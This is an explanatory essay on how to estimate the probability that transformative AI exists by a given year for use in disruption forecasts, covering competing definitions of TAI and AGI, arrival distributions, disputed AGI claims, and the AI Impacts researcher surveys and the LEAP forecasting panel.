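# Estimating the probability that transformative AI exists by a given year, for use in forecasts of disruption

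## What is being estimated, and why disruption forecasts need it

Transformative AI (TAI) is artificial intelligence whose wide use would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. People disagree about when, or whether, it will be built, and researchers have published many estimates of the probability that it will exist by a given year. An economist projecting employment in 2040, or a foundation planning to spend its endowment over fifty years, would reach very different conclusions with and without TAI, and needs these probabilities to allow for both cases.

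Elementary probability supplies the rule. Let D be some disruption by a chosen year, say a collapse in the demand for office work, and let p be the probability that TAI exists by that year. Then:

P(D) = P(D | TAI)·p + P(D | no TAI)·(1 − p)

The vertical bar means "given that", so P(D | TAI) is the probability of the disruption if TAI exists by the year in question. Suppose a forecaster puts this at 0.5 and the probability of the same disruption without TAI at 0.1. If p is 0.3, then P(D) = 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.22. If p is 0.6, P(D) rises to 0.34.

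With these inputs, the formula reduces to P(D) = 0.1 + 0.4p. Each increase of ten percentage points in p raises the forecast by four, and the forecast always stays between 0.1 and 0.5. The multiplier, 0.4, is the difference between the two conditional probabilities. The larger this difference, the more an error in p distorts the forecast, and the more useful it is to estimate p carefully. The difference is zero for a forecast of volcanic eruptions, which therefore doesn't need p, but it may be very large for a forecast of office employment.

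The second branch, "no TAI", still includes less advanced AI. Sarma, Bhatt and two co-authors at the research organisation RAND stress, in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), that systems well short of human generality might pose serious risks in cybersecurity, biology and persuasion. Disruption from such systems belongs in P(D | no TAI), along with wars, pandemics and financial crises.

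Sarma and colleagues are also wary of estimating this probability, and advise decision-makers to use forecasts to build scenarios rather than as point estimates to optimise around. They observe that defence planners prepare for a conflict over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. This advice is sensible for someone deciding whether to write a contingency plan, but less helpful for someone who has to publish a figure for P(D) or divide a fixed budget between TAI and other dangers. Anyone doing either of these relies on some value of p, whether or not they write it down.

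### What has to exist

The formula works only if "TAI" means the same thing in p and in P(D | TAI). Writers have used the term in two ways that are easy to confuse. The research group Convergence Analysis defines TAI as AI that *causes* significant and irreversible changes across all of society. It also cites the research institute Epoch AI, which defines TAI as AI that *would* cause a change comparable to the industrial revolution if widely deployed.

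The choice of definition changes the forecast. If TAI is defined as AI that has already transformed society, then P(D | TAI) is close to 1 by definition for most disruptions, and p has to include all the uncertainty about cost, regulation and slow adoption. But most estimates of p come from people thinking about when such AI could be built. Combining their p with a conditional probability near 1 makes the forecast far too high. Epoch's definition suits this purpose better because it separates the question of when the AI could be built from the question of whether disruption follows.

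In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Holden Karnofsky, a philanthropist and writer on AI, focuses more narrowly on AI that can automate essentially all the human activities needed to speed up science and technology. He calls this PASTA, for "Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement". The advantage is that PASTA is a capability, which one could in principle check for. He then argues that it would transform the world because much faster science would lead to a very different future. The drawback is that this definition leaves out other routes to transformation. Convergence Analysis gives examples that don't require highly general AI, including a narrow system that ends energy scarcity and a dictatorship that uses AI to make itself permanent.

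Artificial general intelligence (AGI) commonly means AI that does most or all intellectual work at least as well as people do, but sources differ on important details. Sarma and colleagues define it in terms of most economically valuable work. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the ARC-AGI tests, describes AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. A system could know every existing trade and still not meet that definition if it needed a million examples to learn a new one.

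Two further terms come from the AI Impacts project, which surveys AI researchers. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labour (FAOL) is reached when, for every occupation, someone could build machines that do the job better and more cheaply than people. Both concern what is feasible. Sarma and colleagues describe FAOL as also requiring economic deployment, but the definition requires only that someone could build the machines, not that anyone has built or bought them. They also use HLMI for an older and much weaker survey definition, under which machines need only carry out most professions as well as a typical human. A reader who sees "HLMI by 2047" should therefore check which definition is meant. Wording matters a great deal, since the same survey produced medians of 2047 for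 HLMI and 2116 for FAOL.

Forecasters who expect AI to accelerate its own development often track an earlier milestone, the automated coder. This is an AI that could take over all the programming work of a leading AI developer.

A hypothetical system shows how much these targets differ. Suppose that in 2031 a company finishes a model that can do whatever a competent professional does at a computer, from writing software to drafting contracts and designing experiments, for less than the professional's wage. Nobody knows how to build a robot that can wire a house or nurse a patient. The company runs the model on its own premises and does not sell it.

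| Milestone | Met in 2031? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Automated coder | Yes | The model can do all of the company's programming |
| AGI (most or all intellectual work) | Yes | It matches professionals at work done on a computer |
| AGI (ARC Prize's definition) | Unknown | The description covers what it can do, and leaves out how fast it learns |
| PASTA | Doubtful | People still do the laboratory work by hand |
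| HLMI (every task) | No | Nursing and wiring are tasks |
| FAOL | No | Nobody could build a machine to replace an electrician |
| TAI ("would change the world if widely used") | Probably | Office work makes up a large part of rich economies |
| TAI ("causes" the change) | No | Nobody outside the company has used it |

Five people could forecast AI progress perfectly and still give five different dates for "advanced AI" if each defined the term differently. For estimating the probability of transformative AI by a given year, a date for high-level machine intelligence is probably too late, and a date for the automated coder is probably too early.

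### Three dates

The company in the example has a finished system and no customers. Sarma and colleagues build their account of AGI forecasts around this kind of gap. They separate three stages: capability existence, when a system with the ability first exists, probably inside the firm that made it; operational deployment, when widely used products or workflows include that ability; and the onset of societal transformation, when it begins to have measurable effects on productivity, jobs, security or geopolitics at a significant scale. Language models drafted most of their report under human direction and checking, so it is best read as a digest of existing literature. The scheme itself is sound, and it resolves some apparent disagreements. For example, a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right.

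The gaps can be long. When American factories adopted electricity, productivity gains across the sector lagged behind adoption by two to four decades. Software spreads faster, and Sarma and colleagues contrast the factories with ChatGPT, which reached 100 million users within two months. They add that a sufficiently capable system might help with its own deployment. Convergence Analysis suggests that if TAI takes the form of agents with their own aims, "adoption" may be the wrong way to think about how it spreads.

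A disruption forecast is about the last of these dates, since D is a change in society, but most published timelines estimate when transformative AI will exist. The simplest approach is to use p for the probability that it exists by a given year, as the sources do, and to account for the delay between existence and disruption in P(D | TAI). The delay lowers that probability for years soon after arrival.

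How widely transformative AI must be deployed before it causes disruption depends on the kind of disruption. Mass unemployment requires employers to buy the system and reorganise around it, whereas a cyberattack on a power grid requires one working copy and someone, or something, to direct it. Sarma and colleagues argue that security measures should therefore respond to capabilities as they appear, while labour policy can track observed economic effects. Both kinds of forecast need an estimate of when transformative AI will exist, but a forecast of job losses also needs an estimate of deployment, which a forecast of sabotage may largely be able to omit.

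### From a distribution to one year's probability

Forecasts of TAI usually reach the public as a single year, such as "the median is 2040". The formula instead needs the probability that TAI will arrive by the year the disruption forecast is about.

A complete forecast is an arrival distribution, which assigns a probability to each possible year. Adding these up to and including year t gives F(t), the total probability of arrival by t, and F(t) is the p of the formula. The median is the year in which F(t) reaches 50%. The hazard rate is the probability of arrival in a given year if TAI has not arrived before:

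hazard in year t = [F(t) − F(t − 1)] / [1 − F(t − 1)]

Two hypothetical forecasters at the start of 2027 both give 2040 as their median year for the arrival of transformative AI. The steady forecaster thinks the chance of arrival is the same each year, if it has not already happened. The late forecaster thinks several hard problems must be solved first, so arrival is unlikely soon but becomes much more likely once those problems are solved.

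| By the end of | Steady: F(t) | Steady: average yearly hazard since the row above | Late: F(t) | Late: average yearly hazard since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 18% | 4.8% | 3% | 0.8% |
| 2035 | 36% | 4.8% | 15% | 2.6% |
| 2040 | 50% | 4.8% | 50% | 10.1% |
| 2050 | 70% | 4.8% | 90% | 14.9% |

(For the row 2030, the average runs from the start of 2027.)

If the earlier conditional probabilities, 0.5 and 0.1, are held fixed for simplicity, the formula gives both forecasters a P(D) of 30% for 2040. The steady forecaster gets 17% for 2030 and 38% for 2050, while the late one gets 11% and 46%. Someone who knew only that both had a median of 2040 could not have predicted these differences.

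Someone who knows only a forecast's median year can't tell in advance for which other years a guess based on it will be accurate. Bio Anchors, a model the researcher Ajeya Cotra published in 2020, estimates when the computing power to train a transformative system will become affordable. Karnofsky reports its results as a probability of more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2055 and about 80% by 2100. (Cotra and others have since moved their dates much earlier.) A reader who knew only the median, 2055, and assumed a constant hazard from 2021 would get 27% for 2036, well over twice the reported 10% mark. The same method gives 79% for 2100, which is almost exactly right.

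The shape of the distribution also matters when using an old forecast. If TAI has not arrived by year s, the probability that it arrives by a later year t becomes [F(t) − F(s)] / [1 − F(s)], where F(t) is the original probability of arrival by year t. If the Bio Anchors figures are taken as exactly 10% by 2036 and 50% by 2055, and 2036 passes without TAI, the probability for 2055 falls to 0.4/0.9, or about 44%. The median moves past 2055 even though the only new information is that TAI did not arrive by 2036.

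F(t) may never reach 100%, because TAI may never arrive, and some forecasters give a median only for the case in which it does. Someone who thinks TAI has a 90% chance of ever arriving, and whose median if it does is 2050, has p = 0.45 for 2050 rather than 0.5.

### Who decides that it has arrived?

All these quantities depend on an event that people can recognise when it happens, and people have already failed to agree on one for AGI.

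On 3 September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally believed the company had reached AGI, but he left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. He closed with "Welcome to the AGI era", which Axios used as the headline of its report (2026). Three days later Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, posted that AGI had arrived. Within hours the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", as quoted in Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*. Marcus was right about the definitions. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither Huang nor Brockman had specified a definition, a test or a threshold, so the society compared Astra's known abilities with tests that researchers have proposed over the years.

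The best-known evidence was Astra's performance on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small interactive games that come without instructions. Players must explore, work out the goal and plan how to reach it. People can solve all of the games. Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness, the software that connects a model to the test. The Standard harness is the same for all models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so the model can keep using earlier work.

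Which score to use depends on what one wants to measure. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) describes a game in which no frontier model had got past the first level under the official harness. Its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels once it could retain its reasoning. OpenAI's complaint is fair if one wants to know what a model can do in the conditions its makers designed it for. But ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under the Standard harness, and only that harness allows a comparison between companies. Many reports then mixed the two by comparing Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that TNW's own coverage did this, and gives the proper comparison as 62.7% against 7.8%, which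 is still a very large increase.

Even the higher figure would not have settled whether Astra is AGI. ARC Prize found that Astra, with the Provider Adapter, needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels, but wrote that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". The games, unlike the world, have fixed rules and definite endings. Toby Walsh, a computer scientist quoted on the dispute by the Australian Computer Society (ACS, 2026), thinks that the "general" in AGI probably rules out any single test.

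The sceptics' standard for AGI can also change. Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage had proposed ten varied tasks, and would count success at eight as strong evidence of generality. Forrester, an advisory firm, objects that Marcus had earlier helped to write a different definition of AGI, and that several of the ten tasks look more like tests of superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. The objection has some merit, but it does not strengthen Huang's position, because he had not set a standard at all.

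Stating a definition helps, but it can still be hard to judge whether a model meets it. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, the business professor Ethan Mollick assessed a newer model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, against a definition he gave at the outset: as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that can be done on a computer. He concluded that it "almost" met the definition. The model designed a study of company registration fees that he thought was better than what second-year doctoral students produce, but the paper ran to 182 pages because the model answered every criticism with a new analysis and cut nothing. Another reader might apply the same definition to the same paper and conclude that the model meets it.

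By November 2026 the argument had moved on to a higher threshold, superintelligence. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the pattern of the prime numbers. Two independent groups declared "full confidence" in the proof the day after he published it, according to Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI*. Elon Musk then wrote that superintelligence had arrived, but he named no model that had reached it and, as El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) notes, gave no specific evidence in the post. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate* (2026) reports that the AI researcher Yann LeCun replied that no car can yet drive itself in all conditions, something most 17-year-olds learn to do in about 20 hours. The two were applying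 different tests, since Musk was looking at the hardest thing AI had done and LeCun at easy things it still could not do.

A looser definition of AGI can inflate a disruption forecast. Suppose the forecaster from the beginning uses AGI in place of TAI, with p = 0.3, conditional probabilities of 0.5 and 0.1, and a forecast of 0.22. Brockman's statement persuades her that AGI exists, so she sets p to 1. If she changes nothing else, her forecast rises by 28 percentage points to 0.5. But if she has only accepted a looser use of the word, and has learned nothing new about what AI can do, disruption is no more likely than before and her forecast should still be 0.22. She needs to lower P(D | AGI), because her 0.5 was an estimate for a much stronger kind of system than the one she now calls AGI.

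Someone who sides with Marcus can reasonably keep p at 0.3, but would make the opposite mistake by concluding that Astra doesn't change the forecast. Astra is the first model that OpenAI has placed at its "critical" level for cybersecurity, which, as Axios explains, means that it can potentially find and exploit unknown weaknesses in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. If D is a major attack on infrastructure, that is a reason to raise the 0.1.

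## Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024 about when they expected machines to outperform people at every task (HLMI) and in every occupation (FAOL). The researchers gave probabilities as well as dates, so their answers can provide a value of p for almost any year.

AI Impacts writes to every researcher it can reach who has recently published at certain leading venues. In 2022 these were the machine-learning conferences NeurIPS and ICML. In 2023 it added three more conferences and a journal, wrote to about 20,000 people and heard back from 2,778, a response rate it puts at 15%. Katja Grace, who leads the project, explains in its *FAQ* on the survey's methods that AI Impacts pays respondents, sends many reminders and describes the topic in the invitation only as "the future of AI progress".

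AI Impacts ran the latest round in December 2024 and published it in September 2026 under the title *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The Hungarian business news site Portfolio reports in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) that invitations to 19,874 addresses brought 2,052 replies, or about 10%. The project then removed people it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580.

### Two formats for one question

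*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025), which covers the 2022 and 2023 rounds, gives the fullest account of the method. Respondents estimated when HLMI would be feasible if science continues without major disruption, each giving three pairs of a year and a probability in one of two formats.

Half the respondents, chosen at random, estimated probabilities for fixed years. For HLMI, they gave the probability that it would be feasible within 10, 20 and 40 years. The other half estimated how many years it would take for the probability of HLMI to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. Each person answered in the same format throughout the questionnaire.

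A respondent with a settled view should describe the same probability curve in either question format. If she thinks in 2023 that HLMI has a 50% chance of arriving by 2043, she should answer "50%" when asked how likely it is by 2043, and "20 years" when asked how long it will take to reach a 50% chance. Respondents were assigned to the formats at random, so the two halves should hold similar views on average.

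In the 2023 survey, half of the researchers estimated how many years it would take for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) to reach fixed probabilities, and the other half estimated its probability by fixed years. The 50% point came after 17 years in the first group's answers and after 34 in the second's. The 2016 and 2022 surveys showed a gap in the same direction. Researchers' forecasts evidently depend a good deal on how the question is framed.

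### From three answers to one curve

No respondent was asked to draw an arrival distribution, so the analysts have to build one from the answers.

They begin with one person's three points and look for a smooth curve that passes close to them. Grace and colleagues use the gamma distribution, a family of curves often applied to waiting times. It starts at zero, rises towards 100% and can have a long tail of late dates. Its formula is:

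F(t) = (1/Γ(k)) ∫₀^(t/θ) x^(k−1) e^(−x) dx

Here t is the number of years after the survey, k sets the shape of the curve, θ stretches it along the time axis, and Γ(k) is a constant that makes the total probability 100%. A computer searches for the values of k and θ that minimize the sum of the squared differences between the person's stated probabilities and the curve's.

After doing this for everyone, the analysts average the individual probabilities for each future year to get the aggregate curve. The headline date is the year in which this curve reaches 50%.

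Two invented respondents illustrate the procedure, using the median answers from the two halves of the 2023 sample. The first, in the fixed-probability format, gives HLMI a 10% chance within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 50. The second, in the fixed-year format, gives it 10% within 10 years, 30% within 20 and 50% within 40. A gamma curve with k = 1.5 and θ = 17 matches the first respondent's answers except the last, where it gives 88% instead of 90%. No gamma curve passes through all three of the second respondent's points, and the closest gives about 13%, 27% and 51%.

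The two curves give 50% and 27% for 2043, 20 years after the survey, which average to about 38%. The average reaches 50% in about 2050, so a survey of these two people would report "HLMI by 2050", although neither of them named that year.

In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, the aggregate forecast gives a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. For full automation of labor (FAOL), it gives a 10% chance by 2037 and a 50% chance by 2116. The HLMI forecast is based on answers from 1,714 people and the FAOL forecast on answers from 774, because AI Impacts asks most questions of only a random subset of respondents.

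Averaging probabilities limits the effect of extreme answers, because no probability can exceed 100%. When the years are averaged instead, a few enormous answers raise the mean time to a 50% chance of full automation of labor (FAOL) to about 784,000 years.

When probabilities are averaged, a few researchers with very short timelines can raise the estimate for early dates. If one researcher in five gives HLMI a 50% chance by some year and the other four give it none, the average is 10%, although nobody in the group gave that answer. The effect was milder in 2023, when AI Impacts asked about HLMI within ten years. The median answer was 10% but the mean was 18%, because at least 15% of respondents gave a probability of 50% or more. The estimate of a 10% chance by 2027 therefore depends heavily on a minority with very short timelines.

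### How the dates have moved

| Survey | Respondents | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of FAOL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
| June–August 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

The figures for 2024 come from Portfolio, which gives 2059 instead of 2060 for the 2022 round. The forecast time until high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) fell from 45 years in the first survey to about 18 in the latest.

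Nearly all of the shift toward earlier dates came after 2022. Between the first two surveys, the date for HLMI moved by only one year, and the date for FAOL became 28 years later. Both dates then became much earlier in the sixteen months that included the release of ChatGPT. The 2023 survey also added researchers from four new venues, but Grace and colleagues found that their opinions were similar to those of researchers from the original two.

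The shift also appears in the raw answers, before any curve fitting. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the paper on the first survey, reports median estimates of 50 years until a 10% chance of FAOL, 100 years until a 50% chance and 200 years until a 90% chance. In 2023, the medians were 40, 70 and 100 years among the half of respondents who were given fixed probabilities.

It is less clear why the respondents changed their minds. Each round also asks about narrower milestones, such as folding laundry or writing a song that listeners can't tell from a real artist's. For the 32 milestones that appeared in both 2022 and 2023, the expected date moved earlier by only one year on average, and for 11 of them it moved later. The expected date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier over the same period. Perhaps researchers came to think that the remaining steps after these milestones would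 be shorter, or perhaps their mood changed more than their detailed expectations did. Grace and colleagues also estimated the date a third way, by asking respondents how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered since they began working in it. Extending that progress at a steady rate gave a median of 19 more years, which is closer to the newer HLMI figure of 24 years than to the FAOL figure of 93.

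*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports an older survey, from 2012 and 2013, that is easy to misread beside this table. It polled four groups: participants in a conference on the philosophy of AI, participants in conferences on AGI, members of the Greek AI association, and the 100 most cited AI authors. Of 549 people, 170 replied. Their median dates for HLMI were 2022 for a 10% chance, 2040 for 50% and 2075 for 90%.

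The date for HLMI was 2040 in Müller and Bostrom's survey and 2042 in the latest round. Müller and Bostrom used an older, weaker definition of HLMI that covers only most professions, so researchers now give roughly the same date for a much harder achievement.

The older figures also have problems with sampling and averaging. Of the 170 replies, 72 came from the AGI conferences, whose participants had chosen to work on general AI. Their median was 2040, compared with 2050 for both the Greek researchers and the most cited authors. The published averages also leave out anyone who ticked "never", as 28 people did for the 90% question, so 2075 is too early as a summary of the whole group's answers to that question.

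Müller and Bostrom remarked that people tend to predict that human-level AI is about 25 years away, no matter when they are asked. The AI Impacts series doesn't follow that pattern, since its respondents' estimates have fallen from 45 years to 18.

The December 2024 answers were more than 18 months old when they were published. In a newer but small poll, the trade publication Cybernews questioned 103 researchers between 1 and 9 October 2026, as reported in Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026). Cybernews defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks unlike those in its training. By that definition, 22% of the researchers thought AGI already existed, 24% expected it within two years and 19% expected it in three to five years.

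About two-thirds of the researchers polled expect AGI within five years or think it is already here. This figure is a share of respondents and shouldn't be used as a probability of 0.66, since someone who picks "within two years" may be only 55% sure. More than half of the same researchers (52%) also said that AGI requires a fundamental breakthrough, so at least 18% must hold both views. That is possible if they expect the breakthrough soon, but odd for anyone who believes AGI has already arrived. The poll suggests that opinion has kept moving since 2024, but it is too small, and its definition of AGI too different, to show by how much.

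### The probability for 2043

A forecaster who needs p for one year has to choose a question, a format and a way of averaging the answers. The 2023 survey allows a direct comparison for 2043, because the fixed-year half answered a question about exactly 20 years ahead. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) re-analyses the same data and gives the raw answers.

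| Probability by 2043 | Fixed years, mean answer | Fixed years, median answer | Fixed probabilities, median answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 35% | 30% | 50% |
| FAOL | 12% | 2% | below 10% |

The last column is calculated from the answers of the fixed-probability half. Their median time to a 50% chance of HLMI was 20 years, so half of them gave HLMI at least a 50% chance by 2043, which makes 50% their median probability for that year. Their median time to a 10% chance of FAOL was 40 years, so their median probability of FAOL by 2043 is below 10%.

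Asking about occupations (full automation of labor, or FAOL) instead of tasks (high-level machine intelligence, or HLMI) has the largest effect, lowering the mean answer from 35% to 12% and the median from 30% to 2%. This drop is very hard to justify, since a machine that can do every task better and more cheaply than a person can presumably do every job that consists of those tasks. FAOL should therefore be at least as likely as HLMI by any given year.

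Grace and colleagues say they don't know what explains the gap between the HLMI and FAOL forecasts, which exceeded sixty years in each of their first three surveys and was 56 years in the fourth. They point to differences in how the questions were presented. Before the FAOL question, respondents had to estimate when the work of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, and then think of an occupation that would be among the last to go. Anyone who has just thought about the hardest job to automate will probably give a later date for all jobs. Respondents to the HLMI question had no such prompt and may not have considered the hard cases.

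The question format matters almost as much for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), changing the median from 30% to 50%. The fixed-year format gives the probability that a disruption forecast needs, but that is no reason to think the answers are more accurate. The published curve combines answers from both formats.

Averaging makes a modest difference to HLMI (35% against 30%) and a large one to FAOL (12% against 2%), because most respondents gave FAOL almost no chance by 2043 while a few gave it a high one. Fitting a gamma curve can badly distort a single person's view, because the curve has only two adjustable numbers and can't always match three points. Adamczewski shows one respondent who gave a milestone a 90% chance within 150 years, but whose fitted curve gives 99.98%. The fitting rule counts this as a small error of ten percentage points, but it multiplies the odds by 777. When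 he replaces the gamma with flexible curves that pass through all three points, the aggregate barely changes.

In the example formula from the beginning, P(D) = 0.1 + 0.4p. Two values of p from the same survey in the same month, 0.02 and 0.5, give probabilities of disruption by 2043 of about 11% and 30%, respectively.

A careful forecast would remove some of this spread, because the conditional probabilities should change with the milestone. If a forecaster uses FAOL, the branch without it includes every world in which machines do nearly all work but can't yet replace the last few occupations, so her 0.1 for that branch would be far too low. Adjusting the conditional probabilities wouldn't reduce the difference between 30% and 50%, since both figures use the same milestone.

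HLMI is also the better of the two for estimating TAI. TAI should arrive no later than HLMI, so the respondents' answers about HLMI, if right, give a minimum for p.

### A range instead of a median

Adamczewski objects to how people report these results. He finds that the HLMI date has circulated far more widely than the FAOL date, and that a single median year hides how uncertain the respondents are. He prefers to merge the answers to the two questions and quote the years in which the merged curve reaches 20% and 80%.

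| Curve, from 2023 answers | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, gamma curves, mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, gamma curves, mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| HLMI and FAOL merged, flexible curves, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(His calculation puts the 50% year for FAOL at 2110, slightly earlier than the published 2116.)

In his summary, full automation will most likely become feasible between 2048 and 2103. This range is more useful for a disruption forecast than a median because it fixes two points on the arrival distribution. A forecast for 2048 can use p = 0.2, which gives P(D) = 18% in the running example. The published HLMI curve is just over 50% by then, which gives a P(D) of about 30%.

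Merging the answers to the two questions makes sense if researchers had the same event in mind for both and answered differently because of the wording, since each question is then a distorted measurement of one opinion. If they were thinking of two different events, the merged curve doesn't forecast either one. Adamczewski has only moderate confidence that merging is an improvement.

The other important change is that he uses the median respondent at each year instead of the mean, and he has very low confidence in this choice. He made it largely for convenience, because the median gives the same curve whether one takes it across probabilities or across years. But medians ignore how extreme the outlying answers are, so they produce a more confident curve, which conflicts with his aim. The merged curve takes 55 years to rise from 20% to 80%, while the published HLMI curve takes 79 and the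 FAOL curve nearly 800.

Much of the uncertainty is disagreement between people, and Adamczewski's best suggestion is to show that disagreement separately. The middle half of researchers' estimates ranged from 1% to 60% for automation by 2048, and from 25% to 100% for 2103. If a forecaster adopts p = 0.2 for 2048, a randomly chosen researcher might well consider it far too high or far too low.

### Who answers, and what they know about forecasting

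When Grace posted *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) on the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader replied that she was sceptical of any survey with a 15% response rate. She argued that many researchers aren't much concerned about AI risk, and that they may have ignored the invitation and would have answered differently.

With a response rate of 15%, the other 85% of the people invited determine most of the true average. The mean answer for HLMI by 2043 was 35% in the fixed-year format. If the people who didn't reply would have given 25% on average, the true mean for everyone invited would be 0.15 × 35% + 0.85 × 25% = 26.5%. A large sample doesn't prevent this nonresponse bias, because the bias depends on who is missing.

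AI Impacts replies that a response rate near 10% is normal for a mailing of this size, which is true, but the people who didn't respond may still differ from those who did. It has better evidence against response bias. The invitation doesn't mention risk, 95% of those who answered one question finished the survey, and only about 10% of respondents said they were particularly interested in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Among respondents who had hardly thought about the subject, the median probability of human extinction or something similar was 5%, the same as in the whole sample.

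The last check addresses the objection about risk but doesn't test the forecast dates, for which the most relevant comparison is by place of study. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia replied at 84% of the average rate, and they expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) sooner than the rest. Correcting for their lower response rate would make the forecast date earlier.

The survey team finds participants through their publications, and the leading AI companies publish less and less at the venues it uses. Portfolio reports that the team thinks this probably leaves researchers at these companies under-represented. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from companies and universities for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, and found the academics more sceptical that AI would set off explosive growth. If that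 holds more widely, a sample with more company staff would also give earlier dates.

It might not give better dates, though. Company researchers have seen systems that nobody outside has seen, but they work for firms that profit from high expectations. Sarma and colleagues raise a similar worry about the whole profession, since people who are optimistic about AI may be more likely to enter the field. That bias would remain even if every researcher responded.

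Grace and colleagues acknowledge that their respondents, though experts in AI, may lack both general forecasting ability and knowledge of the non-technical factors that affect progress. AI Impacts argues that policy-makers still have to act on some guess about the future, and that without trustworthy models, the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the decision-maker's own unstated guess. It also calls the survey's forecasts rough estimates and advises against acting on the exact numbers.

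This supports running the survey, but not treating 2042 as a precise date. The 95% confidence interval on the published HLMI curve was narrower in 2023 than in 2022. Grace and colleagues point out that it narrowed because the sample was larger, while individual predictions remained as scattered as before. The interval accounts for sampling error but not for the effect of the question's format. Anyone who takes p for 2043 from the 2023 survey should try at least both 30% and 50%. In the running example, raising p from 30% to 50% moves the forecast from 22% to 30%. A plan that works at only one of those forecasts needs better evidence than the survey can provide.

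## Forecasting panels, question platforms and market prices

AI Impacts surveys people who know a lot about AI, but it doesn't select them for forecasting skill. Other projects recruit forecasters with a proven record, question the same people every month, or look at prices set by investors who lose money when they are wrong. These methods give very different values of p, partly because the forecasts are about different events.

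### A panel that votes on the outcome

The Forecasting Research Institute has run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) since the summer of 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Tetlock and Karger, 2025) describes a group of 339 experts from industry, academia and policy who make forecasts every month. A sample of the public answers the same questions, as do superforecasters, who have a proven record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments.

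The eighth wave ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026 and included a question about AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

- It can outperform a 90th-percentile professional, by the standards of 2025, in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that occupation.
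- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

(A footnote on the same page gives a different definition, under which a commercial system must beat the *top* human performance on the "vast majority" of non-physical work tasks.)

Panelists estimated the probability that more than half of the LEAP panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and the year they expect this to happen if it does. The experts' medians were 80% and 2050, and the superforecasters' were 80% and 2047.

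The 2050 median applies only if AGI arrives before 2100, so the experts' probability of AGI by 2050 is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, not 0.5. The institute also published the experts' quartiles, which give three more points on the curve.

| By | Probability, if AGI arrives before 2100 | Probability overall |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The overall probability reaches 50% when the conditional probability reaches 0.5/0.8, or 62.5%. Linear interpolation between the quartiles puts that in about 2057. In the running example, where P(D) = 0.1 + 0.4p, a forecaster who used the conditional 50% for 2050 instead of the overall 40% would get a P(D) of 30% instead of 26%.

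For one person, the multiplication is exact. For a panel's medians it is only approximate, because the person in the middle on one question may not be in the middle on the other. Three invented experts show how far off it can be:

| Expert | AGI before 2100 | AGI by 2050, if before 2100 | AGI by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 80% | 76% |
| B | 80% | 30% | 24% |
| C | 40% | 50% | 20% |
| Median | 80% | 50% | 24% |

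Multiplying the medians gives 40%, but the median of the experts' own probabilities for 2050 is 24%. With other answers, the product could be too low instead of too high. The error disappears if the experts who think AGI most likely also expect it soonest, because the same person then gives the median answer to both questions. That pattern seems plausible, so 40% is a reasonable estimate, but confirming the pattern would require each panelist's pair of answers.

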